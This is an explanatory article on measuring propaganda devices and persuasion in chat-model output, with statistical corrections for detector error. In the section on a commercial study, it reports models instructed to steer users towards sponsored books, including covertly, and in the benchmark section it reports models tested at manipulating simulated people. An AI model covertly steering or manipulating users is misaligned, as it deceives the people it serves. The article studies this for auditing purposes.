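Within each group, appeals to fear make no difference to whether people change their minds. In the combined figures, people who encountered an appeal to fear are 17 percentage points less likely to change their minds, because most of them were resistant from the start.

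The topic of a conversation could create a similar pattern for othering. A debate about tax breaks for private schools gives a model more opportunity to blame a group than a debate about high-speed rail does. If people's views on private schools are also easier to shift, othering will correlate with belief change even if it persuades nobody. A participant's country could also create this correlation, since participants in the US strengthened their opinions more often than those in the UK or India.

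To test whether a device changes minds, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could write two versions of the letter about the Mill Street parking charge, with the same facts and request, and include the sentence about drug dealers in only one. If they showed each version to a random half of readers, a difference in opinion between the halves would be the effect of that sentence. They would need several letters to find out whether the result holds for appeals to fear in general. Randomly assigning Gemini's instructions, as in the DeepMind study, is less precise because an instruction can change everything the model writes.

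### Persuasion that nobody requested

*Spontaneous Persuasion* covers conversations in which the model has no hidden goal. The researchers turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge, into one-sentence questions. A language model then played the user in one of fifteen styles, such as argumentative, anecdotal or upset. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 each answered every combination of question and style twice, once with a plain instruction to continue the conversation and once with an instruction to be persuasive, which gives 6,000 conversations.

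Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also served as the judge, chose up to three labels for each reply from a list of 40 techniques. With the plain instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies received at least one label. Logical appeal was the most common, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing in 34.3%. Reflective thinking and encouragement each appeared in about a fifth.

That near-100% rate mostly shows how broad the list is. One example in the judge's instructions labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a "logical appeal". By that standard, almost any reply that explains something counts as persuasive. The table compares some of the techniques with the news lists.

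| Technique | How it can appear in chat | Closest technique in the news lists |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Explaining step by step why a treatment works | None |
| Evidence-based persuasion | Giving the number of deaths from smoking | None |
| Framing | Presenting a setback in a more hopeful light | None |
| Encouragement | Calling another attempt to quit a sign of strength | None |
| Reflective thinking | Asking what is different about this attempt | None |
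| Social proof | Mentioning that millions of people have quit | Bandwagon |
| Negative emotion appeal | Stressing how frightening an illness is | Appeal to fear |
| Time pressure | Urging the user to decide today | Appeal to time (2023 list) |

Complimenting, affirmation and alliance building also have no counterpart in the news lists, so a news-trained detector has no labels for the techniques that chat models use most. The study, in turn, does not report rates for loaded language, name calling or false dilemmas, and therefore does not show how often those devices appear in ordinary chat.

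The judge's labels are also rough. Their precision was only 58%, even though the researchers accepted any label that either of their two experts had used. The overall rate of logical appeals may still be about right because the technique is common, but the rates for rarer techniques are much less certain.

The limit of three labels per reply can also distort comparisons. When the models were told to be persuasive, framing rose by 18 percentage points and reflective thinking fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. The models may well have asked fewer questions that invited users to think for themselves. But replies with more persuasive techniques are also more likely to exceed the limit, so some of these questions may have gone unlabeled because other techniques were more prominent.

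The use of persuasive techniques varied more with the subject of the conversation than with the user's style. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies in mental health conversations, compared with about 20% overall, while the share of replies with a persuasive technique hardly varied between the fifteen user styles. If the mix of subjects differed between audits, an auditor could therefore mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

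The researchers also labelled 372 popular Reddit comments on the original posts. Only 63.4% contained a persuasive technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People appealed to negative emotions about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and cited testimony from non-experts about 8 points more often. Threats appeared only in the human comments.

This comparison supports the idea that people write more emotionally, but the two sets of texts differ in other ways. Reddit users had voted these comments to the top, perhaps because they were funny or blunt. A comment can be a single line, while chat models usually write several paragraphs. Longer texts have more room for techniques. The judge also used different settings for the comments. A fairer comparison would ask people to answer the same one-sentence questions at a similar length.

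### What the laboratories find in their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both audited their models for political bias, which includes slanted wording but is a broader category. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking graded each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five kinds of bias:

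- User invalidation dismisses the user's view in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the prompt.
- Personal political expression presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage stresses one legitimate view and neglects others.
- Political refusal declines a political question without a good reason.

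User escalation is closest to loaded language. In one prompt, the user claims that the US "is being invaded" and asks why the military does not make the borders safer. A reply that itself described immigration as an "invasion" would escalate the user's wording. Asymmetric coverage is more like card stacking, which is not on the 2019 news list.

OpenAI reports "worst-case" bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores its GPT-5 models about 30% lower than its earlier models. Bias was rare on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The three most common forms of bias were escalation, personal opinions and one-sided coverage.

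OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT replies and estimated that less than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all replies, including those about recipes, homework and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, for example, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on the score at which a reply counts as biased, which OpenAI does not give. The cutoff matters because even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. OpenAI also does not publish the grader's error rate, and even very rare errors could greatly change an estimate this low.

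In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic checked its audit by having OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded for even-handedness. The two graders differed most on replies by Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A device detector would have the same weakness, because a polite evasion contains no loaded words.

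Ordinary readers may also notice slant that an automated grader misses. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall, Westwood and Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 people in the US rated the slant of the answers. For 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The study used only political questions and measured what readers perceived, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's low rate.

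### Steering shoppers towards a sponsored book

Studies of commercial advice can measure which product people choose, a more concrete outcome than a rating from 0 to 100. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent eBook readers in the US chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The system randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

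Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted. The last column of the table shows the average share of a participant's answers that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

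| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The researchers assigned participants to the neutral and persuasive chats at random, so this is good evidence that the instruction changed their choices.

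Only 22.3% of people in the openly persuasive chat reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the model had instructions to hide its intent. When people in the open chat did report bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so the main difficulty was noticing the steering at all. A company could not rely on user complaints to find out whether its model was steering them.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically clear. The margin of error is about seven points, so the labels could have had no effect or a useful one. This comparison is also less reliable than the one between the neutral and persuasive chats, because the labelled version ran about two weeks later with new participants.

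Salvi and colleagues then tried to find out which kinds of wording mattered. Three models labelled every book description for eleven strategies, and a label counted only if all three agreed. On 75 descriptions that two people had also labelled, this method had a macro F1 of 0.90. That is much better than most results on news, partly because the researchers developed their categories from the same kind of conversation they wanted to measure.

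The strategy closest to loaded language was "positive amplification", which covers superlatives and emotional wording. In the openly persuasive chat, it was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. It was not significantly associated with participants' choices, but this does not show that emotional wording is harmless, because nearly every sponsored description contained it and there were almost no conversations without it for comparison.

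The strongest associations were with how the model treated the unsponsored books. Users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated all books alike. The difference was about 19 points for flat, minimal descriptions of the unsponsored books and about 12 points for linking the sponsored books to the user's tastes. These estimates hold the other strategies constant, but they have the same weakness as the DeepMind correlations because the use of each strategy was left to the models.

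If dull descriptions do steer people, a detector that looks for propaganda devices will miss part of the effect. A dull sentence about an unsponsored book contains no device to flag. An auditor can find the bias only by comparing the model's descriptions of each option, for example their length and number of caveats. The same comparison would suit a chat model that summarises arguments for and against a parking charge.

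When the researchers offered participants $1 instead of the book they had chosen, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between versions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive versions and by one point on the search page. Choosing between unfamiliar novels is a small decision, and people may be much harder to steer on questions where they already have firm opinions.

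### Do persuasion scores rank models alike?

If propaganda devices persuade people, models that use more of them might get higher persuasion scores. An auditor could check this, but the result would depend on which score they used. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, the model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive. In others, it tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, accepting a false claim or giving money to a con artist.

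Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Across the 15 models, the average rank correlation (rho) between the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25. At that level, a model's rank on one test typically differs from its rank on another by about five places, compared with about six if the rankings were unrelated. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

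Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because each of the eight tests gave fairly consistent rankings when the researchers split its items in half. Refusals explain some of it, because a model that refused a task scored zero. Leaving refusals out raised the average rho to 0.34. Some models also declined indirectly. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that did support the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Its low overall score on this test therefore came more from declining the task than from being unable to do it.

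Agreement between tests also seemed to depend on the kind of task. Results from the five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with each other (average rho 0.56), while results from the three tests of manipulation barely correlated (average rho 0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because there were so few tests. It still suggests that an auditor checking whether appeals to fear make a model more persuasive could get opposite answers from a test of honest argument and a test of deception.

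In seven of the nine tests, GPT-4.1 mini stands in for the person the model tries to persuade. An appeal to fear might work on GPT-4.1 mini but not on a human reader, or the reverse.

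## When is a flagged device a fault in the text?

A correct flag shows only that a passage fits the definition of a propaganda device. The passage may be true, its writer may not have meant to manipulate anyone, and readers may ignore it. Whether the device is a fault in a model's answer depends on whose words the passage contains, what the user asked for, and whether the facts support the passage.

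### Four correct flags

In these invented cases, the detector and a human annotator agree on every label.

| Text | Device | Who is responsible? | Does it count against the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports a smell of gas, and the model warns that a spark could cause an explosion | Appeal to fear | The model | No, if the danger is real and the advice fits it |
| A report of a council meeting quotes a councillor who called objectors "parasites" | Name calling | The councillor for the insult, the model for choosing to quote it | No, if the quotation is accurate, attributed and relevant |
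| A user asks for a forceful letter against the parking charge, and the model calls the plan "callous" | Loaded language | The user for the purpose, the model for the word | Not as unrequested slant, but yes if the letter misleads its readers |
| The minutes record that the council "approved" the charge by six votes to five, and a neutral summary has "rammed through" | Loaded language | The model | Yes |

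The classifier flags the gas warning because the definition used for news covers both true and false warnings. The same sentence would be a fault if the user had described a faint smell of paint.

Lee and Lee list three unfair uses of testimonial that are useful for checking a quoted insult: relying on an untrustworthy source, distorting what a reliable source said, and inventing a quotation. A model can commit any of these when it quotes an insult. It can also adopt the insult, for instance by writing later in the report, without quotation marks, that "the parasites left at nine". Or it can quote one side's insults at the meeting and leave out the other's.

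The letter is harder to judge because the user who asked for a forceful case is not the one who will read it. The user can delete "callous" before sending the letter, but the councillors have no say in what it contains. A strong word for a real grievance does them little harm, but an invented claim about drug dealers could mislead them, so it is a fault even if the user is happy with it.

The charged phrase "rammed through" in the summary presupposes that the council acted improperly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone calls capital punishment "murder". If everyone agrees that murder is wrong, the word presupposes the point in dispute. If the minutes recorded a resident's complaint that the council had "rammed through" the charge, the model's mistake would instead be presenting the resident's opinion as fact.

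### Do device counts measure propaganda?

One objection to device counts is that they measure style, whereas propaganda requires a purpose and usually a campaign. Lee and Lee define propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" for predetermined ends. The American Historical Association's pamphlet *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) complains that people often use the word for things with no promotional effort behind them. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Propaganda and the Crisis* (1947) also includes intent in its definition. Its writer hoped this would prevent the general cynicism that follows when people treat all publicity as propaganda.

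A hypothetical case supports the objection. Suppose a rival shopping centre secretly pays a firm to send the Mill Street letter to 5,000 homes under false names, while a worried shopkeeper sends the same letter once, under her own name. Only the firm is running a campaign, yet a detector finds four devices in each copy. If the firm rewrote its letter in plain prose, the detector would find none, even though the campaign would continue. An audit should therefore report the device it found, such as "loaded language in 3% of summaries", rather than "3% propaganda".

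The usual reply is that wording affects readers whatever its author intended. A councillor reads the same word, "callous", in both letters, and a model with no purpose of its own could still make a plan sound cruel. This is a good reason to count devices in model output, but it assumes that the wording has an effect, which a count cannot show. In the Google DeepMind experiment, for instance, extra manipulative cues had no clear effect on opinions about public policy.

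Readers may also react differently when they know who is behind a text. Researchers could test this by writing a loaded and a plain version of the letter and telling a random half of each version's readers that a rival business had paid for it. If the loaded wording changed opinions equally in both groups, it would matter regardless of who readers thought was behind the letter. If the effect disappeared among readers told about the payment, an audit of wording alone would leave out an important factor, which is whether readers know who paid.

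Adding intent to the labels would not easily solve the problem, because intent is hard to infer from a text. Stähelin and colleagues describe a tweet on which annotators disagreed about whether the aim was to shift blame, distort reality or delegitimise an opponent. Their agreement on that tweet had an alpha of only 0.18.

Liu and colleagues report better results when models described an author's intent in a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.85 to 0.88 for similarity to the reference descriptions, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for describing the feelings a text evokes. But a much smaller Llama model scored 0.84 to 0.86 on intent, and extra training made little difference. The measure may therefore barely distinguish good guesses from poor ones.

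The instructions given to a chat model often reveal someone's purpose, which helps an auditor. Liu and colleagues set the intent of their synthetic articles before GPT-4 wrote them. A company's hidden instruction to promote certain books is also good evidence of the company's intent, whatever one believes about the model's.

### The quarrel over device-spotting

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis faced a version of this problem almost as soon as it published its seven devices. In the autumn of 1937, the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays mocked the idea of using a sieve to drain away propaganda and keep "nuggets of truth". Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, also quotes the sociologist William Garber, who wrote in 1942 that "understanding does not necessarily follow the breaking-down of a statement". A councillor cannot tell whether the parking charge is a good idea just by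 identifying "callous" in a letter.

Other critics worried about the effect on the public. According to Sproule, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. The columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of creating a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. He thought the resulting "universal skepticism" helped Hitler by making Americans indecisive. Many teachers came to feel that the devices could not be used to separate good propaganda from bad. They moved to exercises in linking premises to conclusions, often on invented or non-political subjects.

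The Institute's directors disagreed about the method, and two of them resigned in 1941, as Time's *From Analysis to Propaganda* (1941) reported. One of the two, Eduard Lindeman, was a former president of the Institute who supported American intervention in the war. He complained that a bulletin on strikes and defence profits contained more propaganda than analysis: "The word millionaire is twice used in a name-calling manner." Even if his count was right, this small audit of the Institute's prose had no bearing on whether the bulletin's claims about profits were true.

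Clyde Miller, who devised the seven devices, replied that the Institute had analysed Nazi, Communist and democratic propaganda alike. "Everyone wants the other fellow's propaganda analyzed, but not his own," Miller told the magazine. The Institute also never presented a device as proof of falsehood. In its first bulletin, it promised to analyse propaganda and "try to see how much truth there is in it". Lee and Lee told readers to "separate the device from the idea" and then judge the idea on its merits. To limit cynicism, the Institute had students examine where their own opinions came from and told readers to judge separately whether propaganda served a useful end.

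This defence answers Garber only in part. The Institute agreed that naming a device does not settle what is true, but the list was much easier to teach than the investigation that should follow. Canseco (2020) observes in *Riflessioni attorno alle tipologie argomentative veicolate dai media* that people still tend to dismiss an argument as irrational or fallacious as soon as they class it as propaganda. A public table of "manipulation scores" for chat models could likewise lead people to dismiss accurate answers.

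The evidence for general distrust is weaker. Sproule attributes the framework's decline more to politics than to teaching, since liberals who wanted to rally the country against Hitler no longer welcomed criticism of British and American propaganda. He cites no measurement of cynicism among pupils. He does mention a different weakness, which is that in experiments, learning about the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes.

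Bauer also criticises the Institute for judging propaganda good or bad by whether it fitted "democratic principles", while defining those principles by its own progressive politics and presenting the result as science. Any auditor who decides which flags count against a model also needs a standard, and should publish it before looking at the results. Otherwise, the auditor may excuse a frightening passage about climate change and penalise one about immigration, or the reverse, without noticing.

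### When is an appeal to fear reasonable?

Some of the Institute's critics also objected to its suspicion of emotion. In his 1940 essay *The Corruption of Liberalism*, the writer Lewis Mumford argued that a person who meets a poisonous snake needs to feel fear promptly in order to react rationally, because someone who studies the snake calmly may let it come too close. Mumford did not name the Institute, but Sproule counts the essay among the attacks on its approach. The Institute had already conceded something similar in its 1938 volume, where it used a footnote to praise the use of emotion to make millions of people accept the facts about smallpox, typhoid and cancer and act on them.

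According to the encyclopedia entry *Fallacy*, the pragmatic theory in argumentation theory, the study of how people support and attack claims, holds that many kinds of argument traditionally labelled fallacies are reasonable in the right conversation, so each case needs separate judgement. In *Media Argumentation*, the philosopher Walton treats appeals to popular opinion as fallacious in some contexts and reasonable in others. The University of Padua's definitions for a 2021 detection competition similarly accept deferring to an authority as reasonable, but say the authority should not be the only justification.

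Applied to fear, the same approach suggests four questions:

- How likely is the danger, given what the writer knew?
- How serious would it be?
- Would the recommended action reduce it?
- Has the writer left out a safer or cheaper alternative?

The gas warning does well on all four. Explosions are rare but deadly, and leaving the house protects the user and takes little effort. The warning is still reasonable if the smell turns out to come from a drain, because that information wasn't available to the model. The Mill Street sentence does badly because nothing in the draft links a £2 charge to drug dealing, and the council has other ways to protect the shops. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a 20% chance of flooding may justify moving a car to higher ground, but not moving out of the house for a month.

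Research on health campaigns supports asking whether a frightening text tells people what they can do. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) predicts that a frightening message changes behaviour when people believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. Without that belief, they tend to control their fear by avoiding or rejecting the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from about 27,000 people and found that fear appeals were moderately persuasive on average, and more persuasive when the message told people what they could do.

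A persuasive appeal is not necessarily reasonable, since an invented danger with a simple remedy could also persuade. But auditors can use the research by checking whether a warning tells the reader what to do. A health answer that describes the signs of a stroke and tells the reader to call an ambulance is more useful than one that only describes the damage, though a detector might flag both.

### True facts that mislead

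A text can also mislead without containing any device on the 2019 list, which leaves out what the Institute called card stacking. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) reprints the Institute's 1937 description of the propagandist, which includes the charge that "He omits facts."

Propagandists have good reason to rely on selective facts. Cunningham (1994), in *The Status of the Propaganda Theorist*, writes that they prefer truth, though only because it is strategically useful. A false claim can damage a campaign if someone exposes it, while an omission is harder to notice. Macagno (2022) adds that manipulation through what a text leaves implicit is extremely difficult to detect and even harder to justify as a finding.

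In this invented example, a council report on a trial of the parking charge has six main findings:

| Unfavourable to the charge | Favourable to the charge |
|---|---|
| Shop takings fell 4% in the first month | Takings had recovered by the third month |
| Two of the 40 shops closed | Two new shops opened |
| More drivers parked in side streets | Bus use rose 12% |

A user asks for a neutral summary, and the model writes: "Shop takings fell 4% in the first month of the trial, and two of the street's 40 shops closed." Both statements are true and neither contains a loaded word, but most readers would conclude that the charge had damaged trade. A detector would score this summary better than one that included all six findings and the word "callous".

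An auditor can measure this kind of slant by comparing the summary with its source:

selection gap = share of unfavourable findings included − share of favourable findings included

Here the gap is 2/3 − 0, or 67 percentage points. A summary with one finding from each column would have a gap of zero. People should list and classify the findings before they see any summaries, so the model's choices don't influence them. They may also need to give important findings more weight. The gap for one short summary means little, but an average over hundreds of reports would show whether a model tends to favour one side.

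The measure compares each side's share of the findings in the source with its share in the summary, because a fair summary does not need to give both sides equal space. If a report has nine findings against a policy and three in favour, a balanced summary might include three against and one in favour. A summary whose shares match the source's can still mislead if both omit context. For example, "This medicine doubles the risk" may be true when the risk rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, but it could easily alarm a reader who does not know the starting figure.

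Selecting facts for one side is not always wrong either. Lee and Lee compare public debate to neighbours arguing around a cracker barrel in a country store. Each neighbour "stacks the cards" for a proposal, and the others answer. This becomes dangerous when only one side can speak. A user may reasonably ask for a one-sided letter to the council, because other people will write opposing letters. The same omissions are more serious when someone asks a chat model for a neutral summary, because that person may read nothing else on the subject.

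### What an audit should record

To interpret a flag, an auditor needs four pieces of context alongside the output.

| Record | What it helps the auditor decide |
|---|---|
| The full request, including any hidden instructions from a company | Whether someone asked for persuasion, and who |
| The source text, if there was one | Whether the model added, copied or removed the device, and which facts it left out |
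| Attribution | Whether the words belong to the model or to someone it quotes, and whether the quotation is accurate |
| The truth of the claim, with the evidence available at the time | Whether a warning or accusation was justified |

The historian Charles Beard, who served on the Institute's advisory board, wanted its analysts to ask who was spreading an idea, who was paying for it and who expected to gain. Those questions still apply when a company writes a model's instructions. An auditor who cannot see the instructions should record the purpose as unknown rather than guess it from the style.

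Two people should judge the context independently, as they would the devices, and the audit should report how often they agree. Some flags will remain unclear, especially when nobody can check the claim, and need their own category.

The results can then distinguish between models that a simple count would rank equally. In an invented audit, two models each write 1,000 neutral summaries, and annotators confirm 50 devices in each set.

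| Origin of the device | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, attributed quotation | 42 | 12 |
| Copied from the source without attribution | 5 | 8 |
| Added by the model | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Model B adds devices of its own ten times as often as Model A. Most of the devices in Model A's text are other people's words, which an accurate summary may need to include.

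## How can a count be corrected for the detector's mistakes?

An auditor can correct a count by labelling a random sample of the same texts by hand and measuring the detector's mistakes in that sample. The correction matters most for rare techniques, because false alarms can greatly outnumber the real cases.

### Why flags for rare devices are mostly wrong

The detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, had a precision of 0.80 on balanced data. If only 1% of sentences contain the device, then in 1,000 sentences the detector correctly flags 8 of the 10 that contain it and wrongly flags 198 of the other 990, so precision falls to 3.9% (8 / 206). The detector flags 20.6% of sentences, about twenty times the true rate. If the device became twice as common, the flagged rate would rise only to 21.2%, and an auditor watching the raw count would probably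 miss the change. For half the flags to be correct at a true rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8%.

Raw counts can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false alarms and missed cases cancel out at one particular true rate:

break-even rate = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate)

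The raw count is too high when the true rate is below the break-even rate, and too low when it is above. For a detector with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 6.7%, the break-even rate is 18%. This detector would overstate the loaded language in neutral summaries and understate it in campaign leaflets that use it in a third of their sentences.

### Working back from flags to the true rate

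Every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm, so:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, or the share of device-free texts that the detector leaves unflagged. Solving the equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the 1% example, the correction gives (0.206 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.006 / 0.6 = 1%. The denominator is zero for a detector that flags at random. When the denominator is close to zero, small mistakes in the estimated error rates greatly change the answer.

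*When Agents Persuade* provides enough data to try the correction on real model output. The table uses error rates estimated from the 200 hand-labelled Llama articles to correct the share of neutral articles that the article detector flagged for each model. Annotator A read all 200 articles, and B and C read half each.

| | Annotator A | Annotators B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, flagged | 72 | 82 |
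| Propaganda, not flagged | 0 | 2 |
| Not propaganda, flagged | 13 | 3 |
| Not propaganda, not flagged | 115 | 113 |
| Recall | 100% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| Corrected rate, Llama 3.1 (14.4% flagged) | 4.7% | 12.4% |
| Corrected rate, Mistral Small 3 (24.5% flagged) | 16.0% | 23.1% |
| Corrected rate, GPT-4o (0% flagged) | −11.3% | −2.7% |

With A's labels, the corrected rate for Llama is (0.144 + 0.898 − 1) / (1 + 0.898 − 1), or 4.7%. The labels from B and C give a rate more than twice as high, mainly because B and C considered only three of the flagged articles clean, while A considered 13 clean.

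A rate of −11.3% is impossible. If the detector wrongly flagged 10.2% of GPT-4o's clean articles, the rate A's labels imply for Llama, it would have about a 1 in 45,000 chance of flagging none of even 100 such articles. The detector therefore probably raises fewer false alarms on GPT-4o's neutral articles than on the Llama articles that A read. The −2.7% is weaker evidence, because a detector with a 2.6% false-positive rate would flag none of 100 clean articles about 7% of the time.

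Even for Llama, the corrected rates are only rough. The 200 hand-labelled articles included both neutral articles and ones Llama had been told to slant. Some of A's 13 false alarms may be slanted articles that A found acceptable. If so, the detector's false-positive rate on neutral articles could be lower. The recall figures come mostly from articles written to be extreme, and the detector may miss more of the mild cases among neutral articles. Either problem would make the corrected rate too low.

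Hand-labelled samples are also small, so the error rates are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)

The detector flags a share f of n texts, and t is the corrected rate. The specificity s is measured on m₀ hand-labelled texts without the device, and the recall r on m₁ texts with it. With the adjustments, the 95% interval for Llama is 0% to 11% using A's labels and 8% to 16% using those of B and C. About three-quarters of the variance in the estimate based on A's labels arises because specificity was measured on only 128 clean articles. Labelling more neutral articles by hand would therefore help much more than running the detector on thousands more of them.

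*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of book and film recommendations, had a more extreme version of this problem. The specificity for one catalogue came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, the lowest possible rate. An audit that does this should also report the original negative value, because it can indicate that the error rates are wrong.

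### How unequal errors distort comparisons

When an auditor compares two models to see which uses a device more, the detector's errors cancel out only if its bias is the same for both. In this invented example, recall is 80% for all three models, but Model Y writes more about crime and disasters, topics that cause more false alarms for appeals to fear.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
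| True rate | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Flagged rate | 10.7% | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Model Y appears to use the device much more than Model X, although their true rates are equal. It also appears similar to Model Z, whose true rate is 50% higher.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The detector's bias for each model is:

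bias = false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − miss rate × true rate

When two models are compared, the error in the measured gap is the bias in one model's estimated rate minus the bias in the other's. If the true rates differ, some error remains even when the detector has the same error rates on both models' outputs. For example, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 on both, a true gap of five percentage points is measured as three.

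Crayton found a distortion of this kind in a test of whether models make things up. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked their replies for unsupported claims. Across 288 replies, the scorer's F1 was 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on how the user phrased the prompt. On a separate set of 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher when the user sounded certain than when the user neutrally asked the model to reconsider. The reference labels showed a gap of only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

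Those reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too. The differences in false-positive rate were not statistically clear, because each kind of prompt had only 48 replies. But the matched cases give good evidence that the size of the gap depends on which set of labels is used, even though the scorer's overall F1 looked excellent.

Correcting two models' counts with the same detector error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

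| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using the same error rates to correct both models' counts gave a falsely confident result that favoured the wrong model. Using separate rates removed that false confidence, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

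### Subtracting the errors found in a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids this division. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the machine labels and subtract the average error in a hand-labelled sample. For yes-or-no labels:

corrected rate = flagged rate − (false alarms − missed cases) / number of hand-labelled texts

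In the first section's example, 100 of the 1,000 hand-labelled sentences contained loaded language, and the detector missed 30 of those and wrongly flagged 60 others. If the 1,000 sentences were a random sample and the detector flags 14% of another 20,000 sentences from the same outputs, the corrected rate is 0.14 − (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 11%.

To calculate the margin of error, the auditor gives each hand-labelled sentence an error of +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. These errors have a variance of 0.0891, and the flags on the other 20,000 sentences have a variance of 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.1204:

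margin = 1.96 × √(0.0891 / 1,000 + 0.1204 / 20,000) = 0.019

The 95% interval is therefore 9.1% to 12.9%. The table compares this result with other estimates from the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 14.0% | 13.5% to 14.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 11.6% | 8.7% to 14.5% |
| Hand labels only | 10.0% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| PPI | 11.0% | 9.1% to 12.9% |
| PPI++ | 10.5% | 8.9% to 12.0% |

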